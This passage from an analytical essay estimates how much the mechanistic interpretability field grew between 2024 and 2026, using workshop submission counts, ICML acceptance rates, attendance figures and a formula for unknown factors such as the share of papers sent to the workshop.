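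The number of accepted papers would be a good measure of growth if reviewers applied the same standard every year. At the workshop, that number grew about 3.8-fold, but stricter reviewing may have held it down.

ICML accepted 27.5% of submissions in 2024, 26.9% in 2025 and 26.6% in 2026, while submissions rose 2.6-fold. Either the average paper stayed about as good, or reviewers and chairs were in effect picking the best quarter of whatever arrived. In the second case, accepted papers would grow at the same rate as submissions, and counting them would not correct for weak work. The rise in mechanistic interpretability papers at large conferences may also partly reflect conferences accepting a steady share of a growing pool.

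The NeurIPS chairs believe that their 2025 decisions were consistent with earlier standards. NeurIPS reports that space had a negligible influence on the main track, which accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold. But it also had to recruit many first-time area chairs, and it says that larger scale makes reviews noisier. The only convincing way to test whether the standard stayed the same would be to have the same reviewers judge a mix of papers from several years without knowing the dates.

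Attendance is even harder to inflate with a language model. The only figure for the workshop is Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's for 2025, but attendance at ICML rose 2.5-fold, from 9,095 in 2024 to 22,789 on the opening day in 2026, including 2,333 people online. Submissions rose by almost the same factor.

Attendance at ICML partly follows the number of accepted papers, which also rose 2.5-fold, because conferences normally expect someone to present each one. Attendance is therefore limited evidence that ICML's submissions reflect real growth in the number of researchers. Location and capacity also affect attendance. Between 2024 and 2025, when the conference moved from Vienna to Vancouver, attendance went from 9,095 to a figure that ICML (2025) gives only as "8,000+", while submissions rose by 28%. In Seoul, in-person registration sold out for the first time, so more people would probably have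 come if there had been room.

An independent headcount of interpretability researchers would be more useful than any of these measures, but none seems to exist. Someone could compile one from laboratory staff pages, fellowship programmes and university research groups. It would include company researchers who rarely publish and exclude authors who submit one paper and never return.

### Known and unknown terms

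In the formula from the first section, C = (A × w / k) × r × d + F, the count, C, grew 5.6-fold. The repeat factor, d, should be close to 1 within a single edition, except where authors submitted several versions of the same paper. If the 59 desk-rejected papers count as strays, F, and there were none in 2024, the rest of the count grew 5.2-fold.

The figures are less informative about w, the number of papers each researcher signs, and k, the number of authors per paper. Submissions per first author rose from about 1.04 to between 1.10 and 1.14, an increase of 7% to 10%, but this counts only papers sent to the workshop. A researcher who wrote one interpretability paper in 2024 and four in 2026 would look no more productive if they sent only one to the workshop each year. The average number of authors per paper probably fell. If papers with several authors averaged five, it would have fallen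 from 4.6 to 4.0, which alone would raise the ratio of papers to signatures by about 15%.

The largest unknown is r, the share of the field's papers that authors sent to the workshop. Admitting papers that ICML had already accepted could have raised r by up to 23%, and the workshop's growing reputation may have raised it further. But a workshop's r can also fall while its subject grows, as BlackboxNLP's nearly flat submissions show.

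If the share of the field's papers submitted to the workshop (r) did not change, the number of people leading interpretability papers grew about fivefold in two years. If r rose by half, the number grew 3.3-fold, and if r doubled, 2.5-fold. r would have had to rise fivefold, for example from 15% to 75%, to explain the whole increase in submissions. That is hard to believe because the workshop was already fairly prominent in its first year, but nothing published rules out a doubling.

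The organisers could estimate r by checking a random sample of interpretability preprints against their private submission lists. The sample would come from the months before each deadline and use the same definition of interpretability in both years. If 30 of 200 preprints matched in 2024 and 60 of 200 in 2026, the estimate of r would double, but with samples this small the true increase could be anywhere from about 1.4-fold to 3-fold. The estimate would also miss work that never appears as a preprint.
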